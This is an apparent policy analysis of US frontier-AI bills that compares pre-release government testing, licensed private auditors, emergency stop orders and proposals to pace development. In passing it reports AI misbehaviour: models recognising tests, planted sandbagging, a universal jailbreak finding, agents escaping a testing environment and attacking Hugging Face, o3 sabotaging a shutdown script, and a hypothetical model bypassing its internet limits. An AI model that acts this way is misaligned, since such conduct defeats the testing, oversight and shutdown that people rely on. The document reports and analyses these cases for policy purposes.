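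At least 21 days before releasing a covered model, the company would have to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to it, including the weights and the software needed to run it. The center would then let operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, test the model against their own systems, so they could repair flaws before hackers got the same tool. This would be useful even if the NSA failed to foresee other ways people might misuse the model.

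Strictly, the bill would make only access mandatory, although Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) described it as mandatory government testing. Companies could ignore the NSA's security guidance and choose whether to report safety incidents.

By late September, Warner wanted much more. His second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*), would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. As Roll Call describes it, the board would set enforceable technical standards and security controls for developers. Developers would have to put safety plans in place, give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

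Warner called this bill "as pared down as possible", though it is stricter than his July bill on almost every point they share. Most importantly, it holds models to an enforceable standard, which neither S. 2938 nor S. 5061 does. The summer's incidents may have changed Warner's mind about the minimum needed. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who blocked Warner's attempt to pass the bill on September 29, thought it gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. He said he would prefer a role for "independent judges".

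### The 2024 review office

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616, U.S. Senate, 2024), introduced by Romney and four colleagues, is the oldest of these bills and contains the clearest power to stop a release. Its AI Safety Review Office would have designed a standard evaluation for developers to run on their own models and report the results. The office could then have opened a review, requested more material and graded the results against a fixed rubric, with 90 days to finish the review.

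If the office found that the company hadn't done enough against chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks, it could have prohibited the release, but it would have had to explain why. The company could then have asked for a second review or appealed to the commerce secretary, with another 90 days allowed for either.

The bill also required the office to set a baseline of what a person could do without any frontier model. This is a useful idea that S. 2938 lacks, because much of the dangerous information a chatbot can give is already online and testers need to know how much the model adds. However, the office could not have required tests for anything beyond the five listed risks. A model that deceived its operators, for example, would have concerned the office only if the deception related to weapons or hacking. Sen. Maggie Hassan's office, in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan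 Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, presented this narrow focus as the purpose of the bill.

The 2024 bill came close to a licensing system, but strictly it gave the office a veto. A developer would have had to run the evaluation and notify the office, but the bill banned the release of a model only if the office had prohibited it. Unless later regulations made companies wait for an answer, a company that heard nothing could have released its model. The bill also relied on developers to do the testing, which Hawley and Blumenthal object to. Their own bill has government testers but doesn't give them a veto.

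| Bill | Models covered | Who runs the tests | Time set for testing | Power over a model that does badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 (2024) | Over 10^26 operations, and either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology or hacking | Developer, using the government's evaluation | Review of up to 90 days | Office may prohibit release |
| S. 2938 (2025) | Over 10^26 operations | Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible | None | None |
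| S. 5061 (July 2026) | Those with dangerous abilities | NSA center, infrastructure operators and researchers | Access 21 days before release | Voluntary guidance only |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act (September 2026) | New models from frontier developers | AI Safety Board gets access | Access 45 days before release | Board sets enforceable standards |

### What testers can find in 21 or 45 days

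Testers can do a good deal in three weeks if their staff and tools are ready. Automated tests, such as large sets of questions with known answers, take hours or days. Skilled red teams are also fairly quick. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that had tested more than 30 advanced systems, reported in December 2025 that it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it examined. A universal jailbreak is a method that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. The institute also compared the safeguards against biological misuse in two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to break the first and more than seven hours to break the second, both well within three weeks.

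CAISI had a comparable success in 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Its staff found two previously unknown security flaws that, combined with another attack, would have let someone take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day after CAISI reported them. This is good evidence that government testers can find flaws a leading company missed, but weaker evidence for a mandate, since OpenAI had invited the testing.

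Testing whether a model helps an amateur do something dangerous in the physical world takes the longest. In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks related to making viruses. Some had help from AI models, and the rest had only the internet. The work took about eight weeks, not counting recruitment or analysis. Neither of Warner's deadlines leaves enough time for a trial like that on the finished model. Testers would have to rely on written questions, which measure what a model knows but not whether a beginner could use its advice.

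A short test also tends to underestimate a model's abilities. METR had access to OpenAI's o3 for about three weeks before its release in 2025, and expected that more work on drawing out the model's abilities would have raised its scores. After a release, thousands of users have months to find better prompts and connect the model to new tools. A clean result after three weeks therefore shows only that one team couldn't get the model to do serious harm in that time with the tools it had.

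The model may also change during the test period, since companies often keep adjusting models until shortly before release. Neither S. 2938 nor S. 5061 specifies how much a company can change a model before testers have to start again. Companies might delay all updates, including safety fixes, if each one restarted a 45-day clock, but they could submit one version and sell another if no update did. Starting tests during training would help, because testers would have their methods ready when the final version arrived. S. 2938 would allow this because its duty to participate starts with the training run.

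### Models that recognize a test

The results also depend on the model behaving in a test as it would elsewhere, and growing evidence suggests it may not. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell test transcripts from real ones. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did well above chance, though not quite as well as humans. The same year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had said it suspected it was being tested in about 13% of the conversations from one automated audit. When its researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

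A model might also hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. Scientists from Britain's institute and other organizations studied how to detect this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team trained several models, some of which deliberately underperformed when they saw signs of a test, and another team tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably. Looking only at the models' answers failed because a sandbagging model could convincingly imitate a weaker one. The most effective method was to train a suspect model briefly on correct examples, which restored its full abilities, but this also wrongly flagged models that weren't sandbagging.

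The teams planted this behavior, so the experiment doesn't show how often models sandbag on their own. It does bear on what a testing law should require, because testers can retrain a model if they have its weights but not if they can only send it questions over the internet. That is a fairly strong technical reason for the access that S. 2938 and S. 5061 would require, even with the added risk of theft.

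Models' ability to recognize tests also makes evidence of danger more reliable than evidence of safety. If a model breaks into a simulated network, it can do at least that. If it declines or fails, it may lack the skill, or it may have noticed the simulation. This is a smaller problem for tests of dangerous skills than for tests of honesty or obedience, which are meant to measure how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is checking.

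Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In April 2026, Britain's institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But the simulated network had no active defenders. The result is worrying for poorly protected companies, but it doesn't show how the model would do against a well-defended one.

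### The government's testers

CAISI would need to be much larger to do this for every frontier model. Its parent agency's appropriation for fiscal 2026 allowed it up to $10 million, less than some AI companies spend in a day. By late October, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, called the office "tiny" and found that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. A bill by Obernolte would establish the office in law and authorize its funding. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee approved the bill in June, so it was further along than Steptoe's August list suggested.

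Britain's institute has had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Like CAISI, it has no legal power to demand access to a model, so much of its advantage over CAISI must come from its funding and staff. If a law compelled access but left CAISI at its present size, CAISI might produce fewer findings than a well-funded office that relied on voluntary access.

The bills differ a lot on resources. S. 5616 authorized $50 million for its review office and allowed it to hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service pay rules, with more staff on loan from other agencies. S. 2938 authorizes no money. The Energy Department has supercomputers and weapons scientists in its national laboratories, but without new funding it would have to take them from other work. The NSA's budget is classified, so outsiders couldn't readily check whether its center had enough people for a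 21-day review.

A small office can borrow expertise from companies, and CAISI has begun to. In October, the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of tests meant to help agencies judge a model's risks in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described it as the first from the company's partnership with the center. This saves the government time and money. But Scale has earned much of its income from AI developers, and Meta bought nearly half of the company in 2025, so the arrangement brings back some of the conflict of interest that government testing is supposed to remove.

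Government testers can also come under political pressure. Officials at the center, which is supposed to be independent, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). A president could pressure testers to go easy on a favored company or to find fault with a critic's company. Senators can't tell from outside whether anything like this happened with Anthropic's models in June, which is much of what they complain about in their August letter. Written explanations and appeals, as in the 2024 bill, would make such interference harder, but classifying the results would make it easier to hide.

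### Drugs and aircraft

Drug approval is the most familiar comparison, and the 2024 bill comes closest to copying it. A drug company pays for its own clinical trials, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks the data and can refuse approval. A standard review of a new drug takes about ten months, and the agency has thousands of reviewers and inspectors. By that standard, 45 days seems short and a staff of a few dozen seems small.

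Aircraft certification shows the risk of relying on the manufacturer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated much of the checking to employees of the companies that build the planes, partly because it doesn't have enough engineers of its own. Boeing pilots misled the agency about a new flight-control system on the 737 MAX. The system later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people, and Congress tightened the rules in 2020. The case supports the senators' view that a developer shouldn't judge its own product. It also suggests that a mandatory review can turn into self-certification if the agency is too small.

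The comparison with drugs and aircraft has limits. A drug is a fixed substance with a stated use, and the people in a trial resemble the patients who will take it. A frontier model has no single use, its developer keeps updating it, and the people of most concern are the few who will deliberately try to misuse it. Engineers can calculate how much load a wing will bear and add a margin, but nobody can yet work out from a model's weights everything it will do, and a model may detect that it is being tested.

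Approval before release would also come later in the life of an AI model than it does for a drug or a plane. Few people outside its trials take a new drug before the FDA approves it, and an airline can't fly passengers in an uncertified plane, but an AI company may already be using an unreleased model throughout its own business.

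## The case for licensed auditors and emergency stop orders

The FRONTIER Act would have private auditors do most of the checking that Hawley, Blumenthal and Warner would give to federal testers. The government would write minimum safety rules, license the auditors and remove the bad ones. In an emergency, it could also stop a particular model, including one that a company has never released.

### Why private auditors

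Supporters argue that AI changes too quickly for Congress to write testing methods into law. If Congress had done so in 2023, the method would have been designed for chatbots, but most of this year's incidents involved agents that act on their own. An agency can update its rules faster than Congress can, but it has to publish drafts and take comments, and it hires slowly at government salaries. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the FRONTIER Act the most promising proposal so far, mainly because it avoids fixing technical standards in the statute. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes verification by licensed auditors, favors having several of them compete to improve their methods, with the government able to revoke a license when an auditor's work fails in practice.

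Competition may not improve audits as it does most services, because a company buying an audit may prefer the easier one to the better one. Whether it helps depends on how strictly the government licenses auditors and whether it can tell a good audit from a bad one.

### Three tiers of developer

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sorts companies into tiers by their revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliated companies. Companies in the highest tier have the heaviest duties, and companies in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

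| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Public report with each new model; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Public safety framework; yearly audit; regular summaries of risks from internal use; registration |
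| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed auditor |

Probably fewer than a dozen companies would reach the top tier. Because a company has to pass both money tests, one that spent billions on research but sold almost nothing would stay in the bottom tier, with no duty to publish a framework or hire an auditor. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, could be such a company, because it set out to build superintelligence before selling any other product.

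Under the bill, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them but not lower them. The sponsors presumably want to spare smaller companies as computing gets cheaper, but extending the rules to dangerous models trained with less computing would require a new law.

The casualty and damage thresholds in the bill's definition of catastrophic risk apply only to harm caused in one of three ways. The model might give someone help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. Acting without meaningful human oversight, it might carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage, and the definition excludes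 risks from lawful federal activity or from information that people could find elsewhere. It also excludes lost jobs, which the Hawley and Blumenthal bill covers.

### Frameworks, audits and incident reports

A large developer would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework would set out which abilities the company considers dangerous, how it looks for them, how it protects the model's weights from theft, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. California, New York and Illinois ask for similar documents. The federal version would add minimum requirements, which the under secretary would have 180 days to write.

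The bill would require two kinds of audit. Each year, an outside auditor would check whether a large developer had complied with its own framework. That auditor would need proven competence and no financial stake in the developer, but not a license. A very large developer would also need a licensed auditor, called an independent verification organization in the bill, to judge whether its framework and safeguards were good enough. The second audit is more important because a company could pass the first by faithfully following a weak framework.

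The licensed auditor would report at least every six months, to the company and the under secretary at the same time. The company would have 14 days to describe how it would fix any problems, and the auditor another seven to say whether the plan was adequate. If new information made an earlier favorable report wrong, the auditor would have seven days to send a correction. But the bill doesn't require a new report before each release, so a company could launch a model between reports.

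All frontier developers would have to report a critical safety incident to the under secretary within 72 hours, and to the police within 24 hours if anyone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The four kinds of incident are theft of or tampering with a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Deception that a test was designed to provoke would not count. The July escape of OpenAI's models from their testing environment would very likely count as loss of control, even though nobody died and the models had not been released.

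Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The complaint is mostly right. The under secretary would have to accept confidential reports from the public about critical safety incidents, and an employee could presumably send one. But the under secretary wouldn't have to read these reports, the channel doesn't cover reports that a company is ignoring its framework, and nothing in the bill protects an employee from being fired for sending one.

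### How much risk is acceptable

The licensed auditor's main job is to decide whether a company has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as safeguards good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is.

Suppose an auditor expects a model to produce $50 billion in benefits over a year and thinks the worst plausible disaster would cost $5 trillion. If the chance of that disaster is one in 1,000, the expected loss is $5 billion and the model passes easily, but if it is one in 50, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails. These figures are invented, but a real auditor would have no reliable method for telling those two probabilities apart. The auditor would also have to estimate the benefits, a job more for an economist than for an expert on pathogens, and the bill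 sets no period for counting them.

The test also permits more danger as models become more useful. A model that speeds up cancer research could be allowed to carry a larger risk of mass death than one that writes advertisements. Drug regulators also weigh risks against benefits, but the patient who takes a risky drug is usually the one who hopes to get better. With AI, the company and its customers would get much of the benefit, while people who had never used the model would share the risk. US nuclear regulation is stricter in this respect because a plant has to provide adequate protection to the public, whatever its electricity is worth.

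Congress would in effect leave this judgment to the under secretary and the auditors. The under secretary would approve an auditor's methods when granting the license. The auditor would then apply them to the company, and two auditors with different methods could reach different conclusions about the same model. If the under secretary later decided that models an auditor had approved didn't meet the test, the auditor could lose its license.

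The consequences for the company are less clear. The bill would fine a very large developer for refusing to hire an auditor, withholding information or missing a report. Its list of violations doesn't include running a model that fails the benefit test or declining to make the auditor's recommended changes. The under secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action" and might use them to fill this gap, though that phrase appears among the rules for auditors. Without such rules, a company could respond to a bad report by explaining why it disagreed. The published summary would embarrass the company and might matter a great deal in a later lawsuit, but only an imminent danger could lead to a stop order.

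### Licensing the auditors and removing them

To get a license, an auditor would submit a plan covering its tests, its staff's qualifications, its subcontractors and how it would keep up with new models. It would also have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding sources. The under secretary could ask panels of experts for advice on granting and revoking licenses.

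Revocation would be mandatory if an auditor was found, for example, to have strayed badly from its plan, lost its independence or fallen behind the technology. It would also be mandatory if models the auditor had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless the auditor could show that it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to make. Auditors would therefore have good reason to put every serious doubt in writing.

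The rule works only if somebody finds out that the auditor was wrong. Accounting frauds usually surface within a few years because the money runs out. But a model with a one-in-50 chance of causing a disaster will most likely cause none, so a careless auditor could approve several of these and look as good as a careful one. The under secretary would need people able to redo some of the auditors' work, and the bill would allow the under secretary to order an extra assessment at any time to check an earlier one.

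Private auditors would reduce the number of testers the government needs, but it would still need some who know as much as the auditors do, and those people may be hard to find. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the position of under secretary, though the holder would have to write the framework rules, license the auditors and process their reports. The bill provides fees to cover the cost of registering developers but authorizes no other money for the office. By comparison, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of companies listed on US stock exchanges, had a budget of close to $400 million in 2025.

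### A stop order from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a company called Larch uses a model called Heron for its own research. On March 1, Larch's licensed auditor concludes that copies of Heron have been bypassing the limits on their internet access and could soon attack a regional power grid. The auditor thinks this is an imminent catastrophic risk, so it has 72 hours, until March 4, to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce.

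The secretary doesn't have to act on the referral and could also act without one. Normally Larch would first get notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. If the danger is too immediate for that, the secretary can skip these steps by explaining why in writing.

On March 8, the secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once and can last 45 days, until April 22. The order could have covered everything Larch does with Heron, but it only forbids Larch to run Heron on any internet-connected computer. Unless the secretary chooses otherwise, it also applies to modified versions of Heron and to any new model that Larch trains largely on Heron's output, so Larch can't escape the order by adjusting and renaming the model. The secretary must send Congress a copy within three days.

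Larch has 10 days, until March 18, to ask for a hearing. The secretary then has up to 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the secretary must show Larch the information behind the order and prove that the evidence supports it. However, the secretary also decides the outcome, and until there is a final order, courts can hear only constitutional claims against the provisional one.

If Larch waits until the last day to request a hearing, the decision may not come until April 17. That would leave the secretary five days to issue a final order before the provisional one expires. An earlier request would bring that deadline forward, because the provisional order lapses seven days after the hearing decision if that comes first. The secretary couldn't issue another provisional order on the same facts.

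Suppose Larch loses and the secretary issues a final order on April 20. The order requires a written finding that Heron presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and it expires after 90 days, on July 19. Larch can then sue in the federal district court in Washington, DC, which must set a schedule within 10 days. The order remains in force unless the court suspends it, and the court can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The losing side has 30 days to appeal the judgment.

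Larch can also ask the secretary to lift the order, and the secretary must answer within 14 days. The order must state the conditions for ending it, and the secretary must lift it once Larch meets them or the danger passes. To keep Heron restricted after July 19, the secretary would have to make a new finding based on the facts at that time, and could then renew the order for up to 90 more days. The secretary could renew it any number of times, but Larch could challenge each renewal in court.

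Meanwhile, Larch could keep selling its other models and training new ones that don't depend on Heron, and its competitors could carry on as before. The order temporarily halts one model and its close relatives, unlike the industry-wide pause that Sanders and Casar propose. It would do little to reassure someone who thinks the danger comes from the whole industry's pace, since a competitor might have an equally dangerous model a few months later.

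To issue a stop order, the secretary has to find a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". The benefit test doesn't apply, however useful the model may be. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material one but doesn't set a probability. A cautious secretary could therefore find such a risk in many powerful models, and one who was friendly with a company might never find one in its models.

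Both possibilities matter more because the secretary's power would be exclusive. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes stop orders as the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit might have forced the Commerce Department to explain its June order to Anthropic, although officials could have answered that a narrow jailbreak is a different kind of concern. But if a future secretary ignored a warning about a real emergency, no other agency could step in on those grounds.

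### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A very large developer would choose its own licensed auditor and presumably pay it. There's good evidence from other industries that this arrangement distorts audit results.

The clearest evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to study 473 plants. Under the usual system, auditors often reported a reading just below the legal limit when the true one was above it. For about half the plants, chosen at random, the regulator instead assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant had complied, and the plants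 then polluted less.

Credit ratings provide similar evidence. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, while its rival Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. When John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared ratings of the same bonds, they found that Moody's gave higher ratings on average during those years, and that the difference disappeared after Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers. Decades later, both agencies gave top ratings to thousands of mortgage securities that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis.

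The record of financial auditing is more mixed. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that hid huge debts, while earning more from Enron for consulting and other services than for the audit. After Enron failed, Congress banned auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit, and created the oversight board to inspect their work. Companies still pay their auditors, and two decades of inspections haven't solved the problem of poor audits. The board found serious deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39 percent of those in 2024. In these audits, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence, which doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. The board also deliberately picks many of the riskier audits to inspect.

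The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this evidence. It forbids making payment for the yearly compliance audit depend on the result. It leaves the details of conflict-of-interest rules for licensed auditors to the under secretary, and requires the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, to report every year on whether those auditors are really independent. The power to order a second assessment resembles the rechecks in Gujarat. But the bill lacks the other main parts of that reform, a regulator that assigns the auditors and a common fund that pays them. The sponsors could add both and still rely on private auditors.

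The small number of clients makes this more urgent. A large accounting firm can lose one client with little effect on its income, but an AI auditor with four clients would lose roughly a quarter of its income. It could have none of the financial ties the rules forbid and still depend on the industry, because nobody else needs its service.

The bill would also protect licensed auditors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. People who were seriously injured, or the families of those injured or killed, could sue only for willful misconduct and would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, small organizations probably couldn't get insurance for disasters that might cost billions. But the threat of lawsuits helps keep financial auditors careful, and under this bill licensed auditors would mainly risk losing their licenses.

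In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of each decision. An auditor who arrives months after a company decided to release a model has to rely on what people remember or on documents they wrote afterward. The bill would give auditors access to existing records, systems and staff, and auditors and companies would both have to keep the reports and supporting material for five years. It doesn't specifically require a company to record its reasons when it makes a decision, but that requirement would be easy to add.

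### The supply of auditors

Few organizations could do this work today. METR and Apollo Research are among the best known, and METR's recent work at Anthropic suggests that outsiders can assess internal use if a company gives them access. But both are small, and METR has long relied on donations rather than fees from developers. The people who know enough to judge a frontier model can usually earn much more by building one. The companies that signed the White House's commitment will draw on the same small group of auditors this month, with no license to show which ones are competent.

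The bill's sponsors seem to expect a shortage of auditors. A very large developer wouldn't need a licensed auditor until a year after the under secretary had licensed the first one able to take on a client. An auditor could also subcontract specialized work, such as tests on biological weapons, while remaining responsible for the result. The Government Accountability Office would report each year on how many auditors there were and what was keeping others from entering the field.

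If the under secretary took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules and companies waited until their deadlines, the first assessments would begin about a year and a half after the bill became law, plus the time needed to license an auditor. If nobody qualified for a license, companies would never be required to have the assessments. The secretary could issue stop orders from the first day, but at first there would be no licensed auditors to warn of danger.

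A shortage of auditors would also make it harder to punish bad work. When Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four accounting firms remained that could audit the largest companies, and the authorities have since been wary of any action that might close another. If there were only three licensed AI auditors, an under secretary who revoked one license could leave several companies without an auditor. Fathom's competitive market would need enough auditors that the government could revoke a license without leaving companies unaudited.

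### Trahan's revisions and the competing bills

The sponsors of the July bill spent seven weeks collecting comments on the June draft, then narrowed its preemption of state laws and tightened the sections on audits and reporting, according to a release carried by Capitol Releases. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had criticized the draft, endorsed the revised bill. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, also endorsed it in a statement published by Capitol Releases. Purser called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date but still wanted improvements.

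In *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, Kelley (2026) reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, wanted the bill to cover containment, which means keeping a model inside the computers where its developer runs it. Subramanyam made the proposal after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The July text requires frameworks to cover theft of weights and incident response, but it has no separate requirement to keep a model contained during testing.

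Trahan published a summary of her updated version on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The new version would leave stronger state laws in place, so a very large developer might need an audit by a licensed federal auditor as well as the third-party audit in Illinois's SB 315, unless regulators accepted one report for both. Two audits would cost companies more but provide a second opinion, which the July version would have ruled out. Without Obernolte as a formal sponsor, the new version may have less Republican support.

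The SAFE AI Act, whose outline Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy released the same day, would have the government do the checking that the FRONTIER Act assigns to private auditors. Testing before internal use and release would close the gap between six-monthly reports, and the company wouldn't pick its own examiner. But the bill would need far more government testers than CAISI has now, and a slow office could delay harmless models as well as dangerous ones. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before release, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let a company go ahead unless the secretary intervenes.

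Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has a narrower bill on incident reporting. Reporting is probably the easiest part of the FRONTIER Act to defend on its own, because it requires no judgment about acceptable risk and no new profession of auditors. People in aviation have learned a great deal from confidential reports of near misses. But a report arrives after something has gone wrong, and a company can report only what it has noticed.

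In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to introduce a bill requiring developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). The bill addresses a requirement of any stop order, that the company be able to turn the model off. Finding every copy of an agent that has spread to other companies' computers is much harder than cutting the power to a data center. The mechanism may also fail if the model has access to it. In 2025, the nonprofit Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 test runs, despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. A useful law would therefore need to require a mechanism that works without the model's cooperation, and have someone, perhaps an auditor, test it. It would also need to specify who decides when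 to use the mechanism, as the FRONTIER Act does in some detail.

The Senate talks between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar could have produced a stronger duty than any in the FRONTIER Act. Stan reported that their draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Such a duty of care applies to the company's conduct itself, so a developer that ignored a known danger could break the law even if it filed every report on time. The draft would also let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Gold's sources considered this the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027.

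The draft might have covered fewer dangers, though. Cruz said the talks were about catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, while the FRONTIER Act also covers cyberattacks and models that evade control. The senators hadn't settled how much power the government should have, and they disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models. Licensed auditors could be a compromise, especially since Cruz later objected to giving the Commerce Department too much authority, but that department would license the auditors under the FRONTIER Act.

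## The case for slowing development without stopping it

Supporters of pacing want a law that slows every leading company but lets them keep building. Most of the detailed proposals come from people who run AI companies or work for them. These people know better than most what slowing down would involve, and they stand to gain or lose a lot of money depending on how Congress slows development.

### The employees' letter

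The policy takes its name from *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement AI company employees published on July 28. It started with 1,134 signers, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Models might then improve faster than people could understand or control them, so society may need "the option to buy time". But no company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody has yet built the tools to slow all of them together.

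They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop those technical and governance tools. They didn't ask for a pause, propose a speed for AI development or endorse a bill. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted governments to prepare for a slowdown rather than start one.

Fortune (2026) called the statement's wording careful and slightly vague, which probably helped people with different views sign it. In personal comments published with it, John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved, and Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" in order to survive. Someone who thought the current speed was fine could also have signed, so the number of signatures doesn't measure how many people want development to slow now.

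### Amodei's September essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei called for an immediate slowdown for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. He had also been shaken by the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within six to 12 months, a group of agents that behaved just as badly but was more capable could take over much of the world's internet-connected equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

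Pachocki had come to a similar view. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as writing that no lab had solved monitoring and alignment (getting a model to reliably do what its developers intend) well enough to keep scaling up responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer".

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models then couldn't deceive people or act on their own well enough for researchers to learn much about those dangers. He compared studying the dangers in those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believes an extra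 year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreements with China and other authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Amodei warned that companies would find some kinds of coordination legally difficult without government support, presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors to hold back their products. This is a practical reason for a statute even if every company is willing to slow down. The lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws had already urged the labs to work together, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

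### The five principles for a law

On November 30, Amodei proposed an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He again rejected a pause, calling it infeasible and undesirable. He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI's benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

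Under his outline, a company would have to assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed private organizations would test the models. Evaluators would also work inside each company, as bank supervisors sometimes do, to check whether its safety practices were adequate and worked as the company described. An evaluator who is there every day could notice a problem between the FRONTIER Act's six-monthly reports, but one who works beside the same people for years may come to share their views.

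Amodei proposes letting the government block a release, a training run or internal use that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public", according to passages quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. This sounds like a lower bar than the FRONTIER Act's stop order, which requires an imminent catastrophic risk. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power but doubts that anyone can avoid disputed judgments while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

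The other two principles would directly limit the speed of development. One would impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to make future models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The other would set capability thresholds and block the training or use of models that reached them without matching improvements in safety and security.

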